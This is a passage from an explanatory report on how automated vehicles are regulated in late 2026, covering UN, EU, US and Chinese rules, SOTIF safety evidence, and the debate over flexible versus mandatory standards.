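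Outside observers can fill part of the gap, as the Austin school district did with Waymo's cars. Manufacturers can also review a random sample of uneventful driving. If one stop in 1,000 is for a printed sign, a random sample of about 3,000 stops has a 95% chance of including at least one such stop. People could review 3,000 stops, but they would need to review about three million to find a mistake that occurs once per million stops with the same probability, so this method suits common silent errors better than rare ones.

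### The legal position in late 2026

Countries regulate vehicles in two main ways. Under type approval, an authority approves each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator acts later if it finds a problem.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Is a safety argument mandatory? |
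|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force, expected in January 2027 | Yes, for approval under the regulation |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted, but countries have to put it into national law | Only where national law includes it |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | In force | Yes, as part of the approval documents |
| US federal rules | Incident reporting and recalls, with new guidance in preparation | No, the planned guidance is voluntary |
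| China's GB 44721-2026 | Published, applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028 | Yes, from those dates |

#### The United Nations

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It voted on nearly identical texts under two international agreements.

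Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July. The regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the members object. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the agreement has 62 members, so 13 objections would block it. None of the members that voted in June opposed the regulation.

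Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. It has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that member countries should begin the process of adopting all or part of it into national law, but they can decline if they give a reason.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is a better standard than average traffic, since other drivers also passed the school bus in Austin.

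The rules will change further. Japan has proposed a review of end-to-end systems because their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. It suggests identifying the problems, then discussing possible requirements, before amending the text. Seven participants, including the EU, the United States and China, have proposed at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. That timetable comes from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models.

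#### The European Union

The European Union has had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. Manufacturers must have a safety management system and document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. The European Commission (2025) explains that UN regulations enter EU type approval either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation, so Regulation No. 185 may become another route to approval.

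#### The United States

NHTSA has required companies to report incidents involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. In 2026 it sought approval to keep collecting this data for three years, with shorter reports focused on safety-critical information.

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and offer a free remedy. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. A vehicle can have a defect without a broken part, as Hyundai's recall over "conservatively tuned" software showed. US law can therefore force a company to correct a functional insufficiency, but usually only after someone has noticed it.

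NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until 31 July 2027. Possible chapters cover safety cases, remote assistance and compliance with differing local laws. If the final guidance remains voluntary, companies can still launch without submitting a safety case to NHTSA, though states can add their own conditions.

#### China

GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024 (SESEC, *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, 2026). IGARR's *China* (2026) lists safety case assessment and conformity tests among the standard's methods. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run simulation, field and road tests during development.

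China is also consulting on a mandatory test of whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules, and a draft road-safety law would require a vehicle type to pass such a test before production. The test could expose mistakes that collision measures miss, if it includes the right situations. Six further drafts offer non-mandatory guidance on vehicle AI, including how to develop and test end-to-end models.

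#### Driver assistance

Level 2 systems come under separate rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect on 22 September 2024, covers driver control assistance and has sections on validation and on monitoring the system in operation. China will enforce a mandatory standard from 1 January 2027, with requirements for functions, data recording and user training, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

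### Does the law require SOTIF evidence?

A duty to show that a driving system is free of unreasonable risk in effect requires SOTIF evidence, because functional insufficiencies are one source of that risk. The EU rules already impose such a duty, and UN Regulation No. 185 and the Chinese standard will once they apply.

Requiring this evidence is different from requiring manufacturers to follow ISO 21448. NHTSA's summary of the draft global regulation lists six groups of provisions, including the safety case and monitoring after deployment, but does not list conformity with a particular ISO standard. A manufacturer can use ISO 21448 to produce the evidence, and an authority can then judge whether it is good enough. The ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or a contract with a supplier makes them binding.

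Two other documents help with the safety case for a whole vehicle. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on the design, testing and operation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. BSI's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* exempts systems already in use or under development when it appeared, so some cars now on the road fall outside its scope.

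UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, focuses on the safety case. It lists many hazards and pitfalls for developers to consider, but sets no pass mark for driving performance. Developers can check these lists for causes that their own analysis may have missed, which can help with claim 1 in the sign-detector argument.

### Flexible, or too easy to satisfy?

The main argument for voluntary standards is that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. ISO gives this as one reason ISO/PAS 8800 does not prescribe exact product requirements. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the university's Siddartha Khastgir similarly praises the new UN rules for not depending on a particular technology or use.

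Detailed rules can also have gaps, because legislators can overlook a context just as engineers can. Under the Chinese standard, a Level 3 system that has to stop because the driver does not take over must aim for the roadside, or at least stay in its lane if a severe failure makes that unsafe. This is sensible in most traffic, but a rule that always favoured the roadside would have been wrong in the Cruise collision.

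The opposite worry is that companies can satisfy a flexible standard on paper. They propose their own acceptance criteria, choose much of the evidence, and decide which components need close attention. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that some developers wrongly assume that a component with the lowest functional-safety rating needs no SOTIF analysis. Such a company could have paperwork that looks complete without having examined its perception software for SOTIF hazards.

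This problem remains even when a standard is mandatory. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out in September 2026 that Regulation No. 185 has requirements with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as "definitive validation" of the technology.

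The case for flexibility is strong for how a company designs its system but weaker for who checks the argument. An assessor could test claim 1 by preparing misleading scenes before seeing the developer's list. If that list omitted 10% of the important conditions, a set of 20 chosen independently would have an 88% chance of including at least one of the omitted conditions. The developer could still choose any sensor or model, but would have to explain why it missed the scene in its analysis.
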